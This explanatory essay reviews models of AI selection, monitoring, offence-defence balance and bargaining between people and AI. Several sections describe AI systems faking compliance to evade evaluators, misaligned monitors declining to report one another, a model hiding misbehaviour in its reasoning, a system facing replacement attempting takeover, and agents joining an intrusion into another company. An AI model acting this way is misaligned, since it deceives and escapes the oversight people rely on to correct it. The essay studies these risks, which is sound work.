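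Hendrycks cites the move from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to neural networks that nobody fully understands as evidence that competition already erodes safety. This trend shows that developers gave up transparency to gain ability, but not that the systems became more selfish. Hendrycks thinks some selection among AI systems is certain and only its strength is in doubt. The strength matters a great deal, because a 5 per cent monthly advantage would transform Alder within a decade or two, while a 0.05 per cent advantage would take centuries.

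### Breeders and markets

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders wanted them that way and often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing.

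Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Today's AI is domesticated because developers decide which models to train, release and retire. It would "go feral" if systems began to copy themselves and compete for resources without supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be gravely dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He finds the case for risk from selection better supported than the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself.

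Competition between companies doesn't have to ruin domestication. Airlines have competed for decades, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators set standards and courts award damages. Boudry and Friederich note that the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and its workings are more obscure.

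The comparison with airlines is weakest where harm is hard to see. Everyone notices a plane crash, but Alder's customers may never learn about a cracked container. Alder's shareholders fully control how their AI reproduces, yet they still breed dishonesty because they select for earnings. Boudry and Friederich discuss a related objection, that an AI might learn what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the objection can't explain where the selfishness came from. However, concealment can also spread without a motive, because some copies happen to look better than they are and owners who judge by appearances copy them more often.

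Domestication also serves the breeder's goals, whatever they are. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight. Birch's AI could likewise select its own successors for their devotion to paperclips. Hendrycks had similarly argued that people who select against selfishness may end up with a weaker AI, and that others can still build selfish AI. The domestication reply therefore removes the presumption that competition must produce selfish AI, but Alder still has to select for the right traits and survive the resulting competitive disadvantage.

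### Alignment as insurance

Under some conditions, selection could favour AI that helps people even when helping takes substantial resources. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages of AI systems that share software and infrastructure, so that one failure can hit a whole lineage at once. If people mainly restore the systems that helped them, helping makes a lineage more likely to survive such a failure.

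In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a system either provides a service to people or uses all its resources to replicate itself. Lo and Zhao call the helpful action "aligned", so their term describes behaviour rather than motives. Helping uses a fraction *c* of the resources available for new copies. With probability *p*, a shared failure, or shock, hits the entire lineage. People then restore a helpful system with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. Each restored system contributes *h* copies to the next generation thanks to people, and any system can contribute *a* copies through self-repair.

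If people give no rewards in normal times and *s* is above one half, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run helps in a fraction

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1)

of cases. A result below zero counts as zero, and one above one counts as one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for people who restore unhelpful systems by mistake, and the third for systems that can repair themselves and so need less insurance.

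If shocks hit 2 per cent of generations and helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, then with perfect targeting and no self-repair, *f* is 0.02/0.1, or 20 per cent. Over 100 generations with two shocks, a lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock, because people restore none of it. One that always helps survives both shocks but grows 10 per cent less in each of the other 98 generations, and ends up about 1/170 the size of a lineage that helps in 20 per cent of cases. The 20 per cent lineage also ends up about one and a half times as large as one that helps in 10 per cent of cases, and nearly twice as large as one that helps in 40 per cent.

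The advantage is fragile, as the formula shows for other values of *s* and *a*/*h*:

| Accuracy of targeting | Self-repair as a share of human restoration capacity | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 20.4% or more | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Lineages can become less dependent on people without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of systems, each system's expected share of that help shrinks as the AI population grows. If a system's capacity for self-repair starts at 5 per cent of its expected share of human help, quadrupling the number of systems raises that figure to 20 per cent and almost eliminates helpful behaviour. Lineages may also be able to invest in self-repair. Lo and Zhao found that selection then switches abruptly from favouring help for people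 to favouring self-reliance once the same investment gives more protection through self-repair than through helping.

Rewards in normal times are more promising. If helpful systems earn enough extra to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours helping however rare shocks are. With perfect targeting, a system that loses 10 per cent of its normal output by helping needs a reward worth that same 10 per cent. If Alder's customers can tell which service is honest, they provide such a reward whenever they pay more for it.

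### Who pays for the checking

Restoring the AI systems that were helpful takes effort, because somebody has to identify them. Choosing carefully which systems to restore is a public good, because if AI becomes more helpful as a result, everybody benefits, including people who did none of the checking.

Lo and Zhao represent the problem with two types of people. Careful people restore helpful systems more often than unhelpful ones, but checking puts them at a disadvantage. Careless people restore both equally often. If both types get the same benefit from helpful AI, the careful ones always do worse, and their share shrinks towards zero. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can survive only if enough people practise it. In the example above, even if careful people never make mistakes and AI can't repair itself, more than 71 per cent of the population must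 be careful before selection favours any helpful behaviour. Below that level, careful people get no private benefit from checking, because the systems don't respond to it.

The result depends on the assumption that people inherit carefulness and that it spreads through differences in population growth. Real societies can pay for lighthouses with taxes, and could pay for AI inspectors the same way. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the outcome. But people have an incentive to leave the checking to others even if carefulness isn't inherited. For example, each of Alder's customers might prefer that another customer open the containers and look for damage.

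### Helpful, but not helpful enough

Selection may preserve some helpful behaviour and still leave too little of it for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, each helpful action raises human population growth by an amount *b*, and each self-directed action lowers it by an amount *d*. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to this influence, people need the share of helpful behaviour to exceed

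*d*/(*b* + *d*).

If a helpful action does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, the required share of helpful actions is 50 per cent. In the worked example, with self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, selection favours a helpful share of only about 10 per cent. That would be enough only if each helpful action did about nine times as much good as a self-directed one did harm. Otherwise, if AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero.

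An AI population that can't repair itself is less dangerous than one that can. As people decline, they restore fewer systems, so each shock destroys more of the AI population and its harmful influence falls. This dependence can protect people even when the AI isn't very helpful. With self-repair, a decline can feed on itself, because a smaller human population can restore fewer systems and AI gains less by helping. The outcome then also depends on when shocks happen. In 1,000 simulations that began from the same starting point and differed only in the random timing of shocks, helpful behaviour rose above the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs.

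Nobody knows realistic values for most of these quantities. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Assuming no self-repair and no rewards, the favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. A reward worth 20 per cent of normal output raised this to 36.4 per cent. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't probabilities of survival, but the large increase suggests that ordinary payment may matter more than insurance.

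### When misaligned variants take over

Payment is one way to favour aligned systems, and penalties for the others are another. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, which is mainly about bargaining between people and AI, works out how large the penalties must be. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to people, while a misaligned variant leaves nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, a few misaligned ones can spread through an aligned population whenever

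*σq* < *x*.

The left side is the expected sanction, which Mohseni defines as any loss, including losing customers or being retired by a developer. Domestication is therefore one way to impose sanctions. On this view, much of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics is about whether misaligned systems lose more through detection than aligned ones give up to benefit people.

Suppose aligned variants leave 5 per cent of their resources to people, and monitors detect 40 per cent of misaligned variants and take half their resources. Misaligned variants then lose 20 per cent on average, while aligned variants lose only 5 per cent, so the misaligned variants die out.

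The outcome can change if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors don't report anyone, so if a share *z* of the population is misaligned, detection falls from its initial level *q*₀ to *q*₀(1 − *z*). The two kinds then grow equally fast at

*z* = 1 − *x*/(*σq*₀),

which in this example is 1 − 0.05/0.2, or 75 per cent.

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Expected sanction | What happens next |
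|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 18% | Misaligned variants decline |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | Misaligned variants decline |
| 75% | 10% | 5% | Tipping point |
| 90% | 4% | 2% | Misaligned variants take over |

The tipping point falls quickly as detection gets worse. It is 75 per cent when initial detection is 40 per cent, and 50 per cent when initial detection is 20 per cent. If initial detection is below 10 per cent, even a single misaligned variant can spread. Mohseni expects detection to get harder as AI becomes more capable. A population of near-identical systems could also jump past the tipping point, for example if an update gave most of them the same flaw.

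Mohseni therefore advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. In the example, outside monitors that always caught 40 per cent of misaligned variants would keep the expected sanction at 20 per cent, and misaligned variants would decline even if they started at 90 per cent of the population. A monitor can fail in this way without being malicious if it accepts the same faulty argument as the system it watches, as one would have in the Mythos 5 incident.

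Mohseni shows that when several AI systems care about people to different degrees, those that care less leave the giving to those that care more. The more generous systems then keep less and grow more slowly. As long as some insufficiently aligned system has resources, people's share eventually falls so far that they are no better off than they were before AI, even if another system is very generous.

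### How well the assumptions fit

These results hold only if AI behaviour is *heritable*, meaning that later systems resemble the ones they replace. This describes Alder's duplicates well. It fits new generations of models less well, because developers can deliberately change a model's behaviour by a large amount. Boudry and Friederich add that companies constantly borrow ideas from one another, so traits don't stay within separate family lines. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, Claude Opus 4.8 showed little deception, but Opus 5 broke many agreements. This quick reversal looks more like the effect of a change in training than the slow spread of an inherited trait.

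Selection between training cycles may also be too slow to matter. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after people stop controlling which systems replicate, the typical population took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach the share of helpful behaviour that selection favoured. At two training cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Selection acts faster when the disadvantage is larger. If helping reduces a system's replication by 5 per cent per cycle and nobody favours helpful systems, a lineage that always helps shrinks to about 8 per cent of its initial size relative to a selfish one after 50 cycles, or 25 years. Owners who copy and retire agents every day could see similar changes within months.

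Lo and Zhao's insurance result also assumes that systems in one lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all make the same choice in each generation, the lineage can't hedge, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example with perfect targeting, selection then favours never helping once self-repair exceeds about 0.6 per cent of human capacity, compared with about 20 per cent when systems act independently. Real systems may lie between these extremes. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

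The assumption that variants *grow in proportion to the resources they keep* is more doubtful. An AI that holds its own money and buys its own computers might grow this way. Today, however, developers and customers decide how many copies of a model to run, and they may choose a model because it leaves more resources to them. An aligned system can then attract more business by leaving resources to people.

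Even an AI that funds its own growth doesn't have to give much away. If Alder's shareholders reinvest nearly all their profits, their AI keeps those resources and uses them on their behalf, so *x* is close to zero and a small expected sanction is enough to stop misaligned variants. Misaligned variants have a larger opening when the shareholders spend their wealth or compete with a thriftier bloc.

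*Accurate detection* is the hardest condition to meet. Lo and Zhao show that making up for poor detection with harsher penalties, as one might infer from Mohseni's inequality, can backfire. In their example, real compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, and convincingly faking it reduces growth by 15 per cent. Evaluators misjudge a tenth of both the compliant and the openly selfish systems, but never catch the fakers. A penalty below about 12 per cent of a system's growth is too weak to make compliance better than open selfishness. Above about 56 per cent, faking becomes the better strategy, because compliant systems sometimes suffer the penalty by mistake and fakers never do.

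Better evaluation widens this range. If evaluators make mistakes in 2 per cent of cases, no penalty, however harsh, makes faking a better strategy than compliance. If they make mistakes in 30 per cent, no penalty works. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning led it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Newer models also recognise tests more often, so evaluators may select for good behaviour during tests. For Alder, an unannounced inspection of its containers would probably do more good than doubling the fine for hidden damage.

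## Attack, defence and human vulnerability

Growth and selection are slow enough that Alder's shareholders might notice they are falling behind, but an attack might leave them no time to respond. If the unaligned AI in Christiano's 99-to-1 example can use its 1 per cent to kill or disable everyone else, it ends up with everything, however fast people's resources were growing.

Taylor's theorem doesn't rule this out, because force can violate its assumptions of symmetry and a fixed total. People and machines need different things to survive, and a war can destroy what the two sides are fighting over.

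### What people need and machines don't

Unlike AI systems, people need air, food, water and good health. A severe pandemic could kill Alder's shareholders and leave both companies' AI systems running. Alder couldn't do equal harm to Birch with a pandemic of its own, because Birch has no people to infect.

But today's AI systems also depend on the power grid, on cooling and on chips from a few factories, all of which people maintain. An AI that killed those people now would soon stop working. Losing every data centre would do people enormous harm, but they could survive it, and the AI could not. This protection will weaken as machines learn to maintain one another. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, after building its own factories and solar panels.

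Protecting people needn't be ruinously expensive. If shelters, clean air and stored food cost people a one-off 5 per cent of their resources, their share would hardly change. But they would have to pay before an attack, when the money would seem wasted.

### Changing the owner's mind

Alder's AI does what Alder's shareholders want, so Birch's AI can defeat it by changing what they want. If Birch's AI persuades them to sell their best port, an obedient system like Nayebi's will wait for their approval and then carry out the sale. Birch's AI has no owner to persuade, although AI agents can also be tricked.

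In an AISI study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the message to the listener mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This could put a company whose AI has to be honest at a disadvantage, although it doesn't show that the false claims did the persuading. The experiments also tested political opinions, which people give up more easily than an asset such as a port.

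Persuasion can also favour one set of values without deception, if those values are easier to argue for. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of the people who hold value A switch to B, and 0.5 per cent of those who hold B switch to A. The share of the population holding A then moves towards one third, whatever its starting point. If A starts with 99 per cent, it loses its majority after about 91 years. Christiano would not count every such change as a loss, since people may change their minds for good reasons, but a rival could also choose arguments solely because they persuade.

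Alder's AI could screen everything the shareholders read, which would protect them from Birch but also give their own AI control over what they believe. Letting them hear both sides may be safer, since human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment benefited from a debate but not from a single advocate.

### Recklessness and surprise

Suppose a plan has a probability *p* of giving one side everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. A side that holds a share *x*, and cares only about its expected share, gains from the plan whenever

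*p* > *x*.

In Christiano's example, the unaligned AI should accept a plan with a 2 per cent chance of success. People as a whole could copy the plan but would be foolish to, because they would need better than a 99 per cent chance. Each of the 99 human groups, on its own, has the same incentive as the AI. But if they all gambled, people could still expect 99 per cent only if the failed attempts didn't kill bystanders.

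An AI that expects its developer to replace it has even less to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that such a system may prefer a small chance of takeover to certain defeat. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that a model due for replacement within months might have to act at the first opportunity. People would be more likely to survive an attack by such a system than one by an AI that could wait, and if they did, the attack would serve as a warning.

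A patient attacker can hide and choose when to strike. Suppose Alder's defences fail on one day in a hundred. An attack on a random day has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, but an attacker that can see when the defences fail will always succeed. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay by Seth Herd, argues that the spread of self-improving AI would end in disaster even if every system obeyed its owner, because someone would eventually tell theirs to hide, build up its strength and take over.

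However, a bloc with one per cent of the world economy, which is more than a trillion dollars a year, could hardly hide. It would have to pass for an ordinary company, as Birch does, or stay much smaller.

### What favours the majority

People don't have to match Birch's strategies if they can stop Birch. They could seize its ships, cut off its electricity or refuse to sell it chips. A majority that controls the police and the power stations can take these measures, and Birch can't copy them.

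With 99 times the rival's computing power, people's AI systems could also do in less than four days the thinking that takes the rival a year, provided that the work divides easily among many machines.

Defenders may also get the best models first. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in offensive cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model released that autumn matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. Defenders therefore have a few months to prepare for each new level of ability, as long as the developers of closed models are among them.

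A lead of a few months may grow or stay the same. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, told 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between AI systems, while faster-than-exponential growth widens any lead. For example, suppose each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, and one system starts 10 per cent more capable than the other. When the weaker system reaches ten times its starting capability, the stronger one is 11 times as capable as the weaker. A widening lead helps people if aligned systems are ahead, but hurts them if alignment work has put those systems behind.

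### Cyber and biological evidence

The *offence-defence balance* compares what attackers and defenders must invest to win. In cybersecurity, attackers made rapid progress in 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network on every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

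The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The test therefore measured what an attacker can do to defences that don't react. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off.

Contests with active defenders have been more even. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked one another's systems while defending their own. When defenders had to keep their services running, the difference between the success rates of attack and defence was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that attackers always win, though it doesn't prove that the two were equal, and the models were more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

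AI's effect on security depends heavily on whether both attackers and defenders use it. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats security flaws as a queue that defenders work through, and finds that exposure grows sharply when AI helps only the attackers. A simpler queue shows why. If flaws appear at random at an average of two a week and defenders can fix four a week, an average of one flaw is unfixed at any time. That average rises to three if three flaws appear a week, and to 39 if 3.9 appear. Above four a week, the backlog grows without limit. If AI doubles both of the original rates, to four new flaws and eight fixes a week, the average stays at one.

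*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's argument that extra investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers benefit while there are many flaws left to find, but a thorough enough defender finds them first. This assumes that defenders invest, but some organisations, such as hospitals, install fixes slowly.

The balance looks worse for defenders in biology, where a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that offence already has the advantage and that AI may increase it. A lead in AI might not compensate for this. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model developed.

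### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes combined several of these asymmetries in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes asks whether, if careful people built and aligned an AGI, it could protect the world from dangerous systems built by others. He is pessimistic, and his argument has roughly five premises.

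Byrnes expects somebody to lose control of a powerful AI even if others know how to keep control of theirs. If 1,000 groups each had a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 63 per cent. This premise is hard to dispute because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. But most of the systems that people lost control of would be well behind the best ones, and an AI can be out of control without being able to threaten the world.

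He also thinks that destroying is easier than protecting. The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed, but the evidence from biology mostly supports him. Defences that are strong on average may still not be enough, since *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that defeat in one domain can lead to defeat in the others.

An unaligned AI attacker can also do without human society, so it can use methods that no human enemy would dare to use for fear of suffering too. AI's dependence on power stations and their workers is a good objection for now, but it would not hold in a world where robots could do that work.

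Defenders operate under restrictions that attackers can ignore, such as keeping people in the loop, obeying the law and respecting other people's property. But the law gives defenders police forces and the right to inspect a suspicious data centre. Governments relax many rules in emergencies, though often only after the first disaster.

Finally, *people won't authorise the measures that would work*. Reliable protection might require monitoring all powerful computers or stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. Most governments and voters would currently find this unacceptable, and they would be especially reluctant to let an AI do it. A frightening incident that people survived might change their minds, but we can't rely on one happening.

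The argument depends most on the claim about destruction. If protection took few resources in every important domain, defenders could keep their restrictions and wouldn't need drastic measures.

### The case for defensive technology

Buterin wants to make protection cheap. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts and comments on an essay in which Buterin argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Buterin writes that if one AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

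His example is an airborne disease. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so with all three measures each case would cause fewer than one new case, and the outbreak would die out. Multiplying the factors assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone adopts them. One commenter guessed that fewer than 1 per cent of people would be prepared.

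Buterin is more optimistic about software, because once developers have AI that is very good at finding flaws, they can remove the flaws before release and leave attackers with little to exploit. Against manipulation, he proposes that everyone have a loyal AI on their own device, so that a person facing a superhuman persuader would have help from an AI that is only slightly weaker.

Feasible defences often arrive late or not at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that innovation by itself will make defence dominant in fewer areas than enthusiasts expect. Some defensive tools, such as programs that find software flaws, also help attackers.

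Kokotajlo's main objection is that the AI used for defence may itself be unaligned. If the leading companies merge or buy up their competitors, and their systems are all unaligned, those systems will also design the air filters. Abram Demski added that the systems could produce poor versions of any defence that stood in their way. Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and treating a good idea that the AI had missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that a company which already trusted its AI would act on such a sign.

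Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a delay would matter. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind an unaligned one would lose, and he expected alignment work to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because building factories and weapons takes years.

Buterin's proposal therefore fits a multipolar world much better than one with a single dominant developer. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt every wolf, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that technology and policy should push the balance towards defence, whichever side is ahead.

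### When defence is cheap and when it isn't

*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion as a contest in which each side buys strength at its own price and the stronger side wins. A simplified version can test the 99:1 conclusion. Give people 99 units of resources and the unaligned AI one. Let *k* be what defenders must spend to stop one unit of attack, and suppose there are *n* vital systems, such as food, water and power. The AI can aim its whole unit at any of them, and people don't know which it will choose, so full protection requires

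*nk* units.

People could also attack first. If the AI spends its whole unit defending itself, they need to spend slightly more than 1/*k* to defeat it, but they have to find it.

| Cost of defence relative to attack | Units needed to protect one system | Units needed to protect 20 systems | Units needed to defeat the AI once found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| The same | 1 | 20 | 1 |
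| Ten times | 10 | 200 | 0.1 |

When defence takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, people can protect all 20 systems with two units and keep a 97:1 lead, or 99 per cent of what remains. If defence uses as much as attack, they keep a 79:1 lead, or 98.8 per cent. Both figures assume that people spend these resources only once. If defence permanently took a fifth of what they would otherwise reinvest, they would grow 20 per cent more slowly, which left them with only 8 per cent in the earlier growth example.

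When defending a system takes ten times as many units as attacking it, people's 99 units fully protect only nine systems. If losing any one system is fatal, an AI that can see which ones are unprotected wins everything. If each system is worth only a twentieth of what people have, they keep about 95 per cent of it after the attack, and the AI has used its only unit.

The result changes if people can copy a defence to many places with few extra resources, as they may be able to with a software fix or a vaccine design. If a single ten-unit defence covered all 20 systems, people would keep an 89:1 lead even though attack took a tenth of the resources that defence did. But *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on a threat to open-source software for which attack costs about a thousandth as much as defence. At that ratio, people couldn't fully protect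 even one system.

When attack takes far fewer resources than defence, the AI is also easy to destroy. At a ratio of ten to one, people need little more than a tenth of a unit to defeat it, so the outcome depends on whether they find it before it strikes. If the winner takes everything, people need a 99 per cent chance of finding it in time for their expected share to equal the share they started with.

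## Bargaining, threats and human leverage

An AI that could destroy people's food or power supplies might gain from the threat alone. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with one set of values hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and agents with another set hold 1 per cent. The second group threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the first group gives in, the second group's share grows fiftyfold without any fighting or economic growth.

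### Why the majority can't copy the threat

The majority could make the same threat, but it has little to gain and a great deal to lose. Suppose each side has bound itself to carry out its threat if the other refuses, and the other refuses with probability *r*. The small group gains 49 units if its threat works and loses its only unit if it doesn't, so the threat pays on average whenever

49(1 − *r*) > *r*.

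This holds for any *r* below 98 per cent. The majority can gain at most 1 unit and could lose 99, so its threat is worth making only if *r* is below 1 per cent.

However, once the majority has refused, the small group gains nothing by destroying everything. The majority therefore has reason to suspect a bluff, unless the small group has committed itself in advance, for example by building a device that goes off automatically. An AI could also commit itself by letting others verify what its program will do, though nobody can yet verify this for a large neural network.

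People can also commit to a policy of never giving in. An AI that knows about the policy before committing to a threat has no reason to make it. But if the AI has already committed, or doesn't believe people will stick to the policy, neither side backs down and everyone loses everything. In a single encounter, the majority does better on average by giving in if it thinks there is more than about a 49 per cent chance that the threat is real. However, giving in once encourages the next group with 1 per cent to try the same thing.

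Corrigibility makes it harder for an AI to refuse a threatening demand. Alder's shareholders can overrule their AI, so Birch can expect them to order it to pay once refusing becomes frightening enough. Birch's AI has no owner who might order it to back down. Alder's shareholders could tell their AI to ignore any later order to pay, but they would then have less control in an emergency.

An AI's beliefs can also affect a negotiation. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Dai imagined a question that Alder's AI can't ask its owners about, where one answer would mean that Birch wins a future war. Birch's AI becomes confident of that answer, waits for Alder's AI to copy its confidence, and then offers a settlement that greatly favours Birch. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example, but replied that he doesn't expect an aligned AI to copy its rival so literally.

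### Redirecting threats

Besides giving in to threats or refusing, a party can make threats less harmful when they are carried out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Suppose Birch threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Alder unless Alder leaves a local market. Alder can give its AI a *surrogate goal*, so that it cares as much about preventing Birch from burning $100 of Birch's own money as about preventing the advertisements. Birch can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If Alder's AI refuses and Birch burns the money, Alder loses nothing.

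This approach works only if Birch believes that Alder's AI really cares about the burning. Unlike a policy of refusal, it doesn't make Birch worse off, so Birch has no reason to resist it. Alder also doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether language models responded to both in the same way. Simply instructing the model to do so worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation without seeing the original. This procedure interfered least with the model's other behaviour.

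The models' responses without fine-tuning were less reassuring. In preliminary tests, some never gave in to any threat, while others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to change their instructions before running the main tests. An AI that gives in to pointless threats, for example by paying a rival not to bake pizzas, would negotiate poorly for Alder. The fine-tuning was done on GPT-3.5 in 2024, so current models may behave differently.

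In principle, a surrogate goal could remove the worst outcome in Christiano's example, in which the small group destroys everything. If people's AI cared enough about the group's own 1 per cent, the group could threaten to burn that instead. It would lose the same amount either way, because destroying everything would also destroy its 1 per cent. People would still lose nearly half the world if they gave in, but refusing would no longer lead to the world's destruction. It would be very hard to convince the group that the AI cared that much about the 1 per cent.

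### Coalitions

Christiano also worried that AI systems with explicit goals might form coalitions more easily than people do. Two such systems could agree to build a successor that makes, say, 60 per cent paperclips and 40 per cent staples. Alder's shareholders can't write down what they want so precisely and may not agree with one another.

He suggests lotteries and shared governance as remedies. In a lottery, 99 human groups could draw lots to decide whose values a common AI will serve. Each group's expected share stays the same, and the groups can act as one. But 98 of them end up with nothing, which few people would accept in advance. Under shared governance, the groups pool their resources and decide together later how to use them. This suits people who don't yet know what they want, but they have to keep control of the institution that decides.

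If unaligned systems hold only 1 per cent of the world's resources, even a perfect coalition among them is small. Their advantage in coordination would matter more if the two sides were closer in size, because in Taylor's example of the most popular option, a coordinated majority can take nearly everything. So far, AI systems don't seem unusually good at keeping agreements. In the vending contest of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its partners immediately after they accepted its proposed price.

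### What people had and what they can fall back on

People can also get a bad deal without an explicit threat. Mohseni distinguishes the *no-interaction baseline*, which is what each side would have without the other, from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if talks fail. For people, the baseline is their welfare before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which for people may be worse than life before AI.

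In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share *x*, their welfare is

1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

Suppose a breakdown in talks would halve people's welfare, from 0.64 to 0.32, and the AI offers them 5 per cent of all resources, which would give them a welfare of 0.39. They should accept, but they would still be almost 40 per cent worse off than before AI. The breakdown could be a war, but people would also lose welfare if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

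### When exchange protects people

An AI that doesn't care about people will still pay them if it needs what they supply. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people. Let *γ* be the damage people could do to it if talks fail, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI will then concede less than

1 − *θ* + *γ*

of all resources. If people need a tenth of them to match their earlier welfare, the results are as follows.

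| Output the AI could produce without people | Damage people could do | Limit on what the AI concedes | Can people match their earlier welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 30% | Yes |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | No |
| 95% | 10% | 15% | Yes |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | No |

The AI's capability doesn't affect the first two rows, because greater capability raises its output with people and without them by the same proportion. But greater capability does make any fixed damage a smaller share of that output. If people can destroy two units of output, that is a fifth of what an AI with a capability of 10 can produce, but only a five-hundredth when its capability is 1,000.

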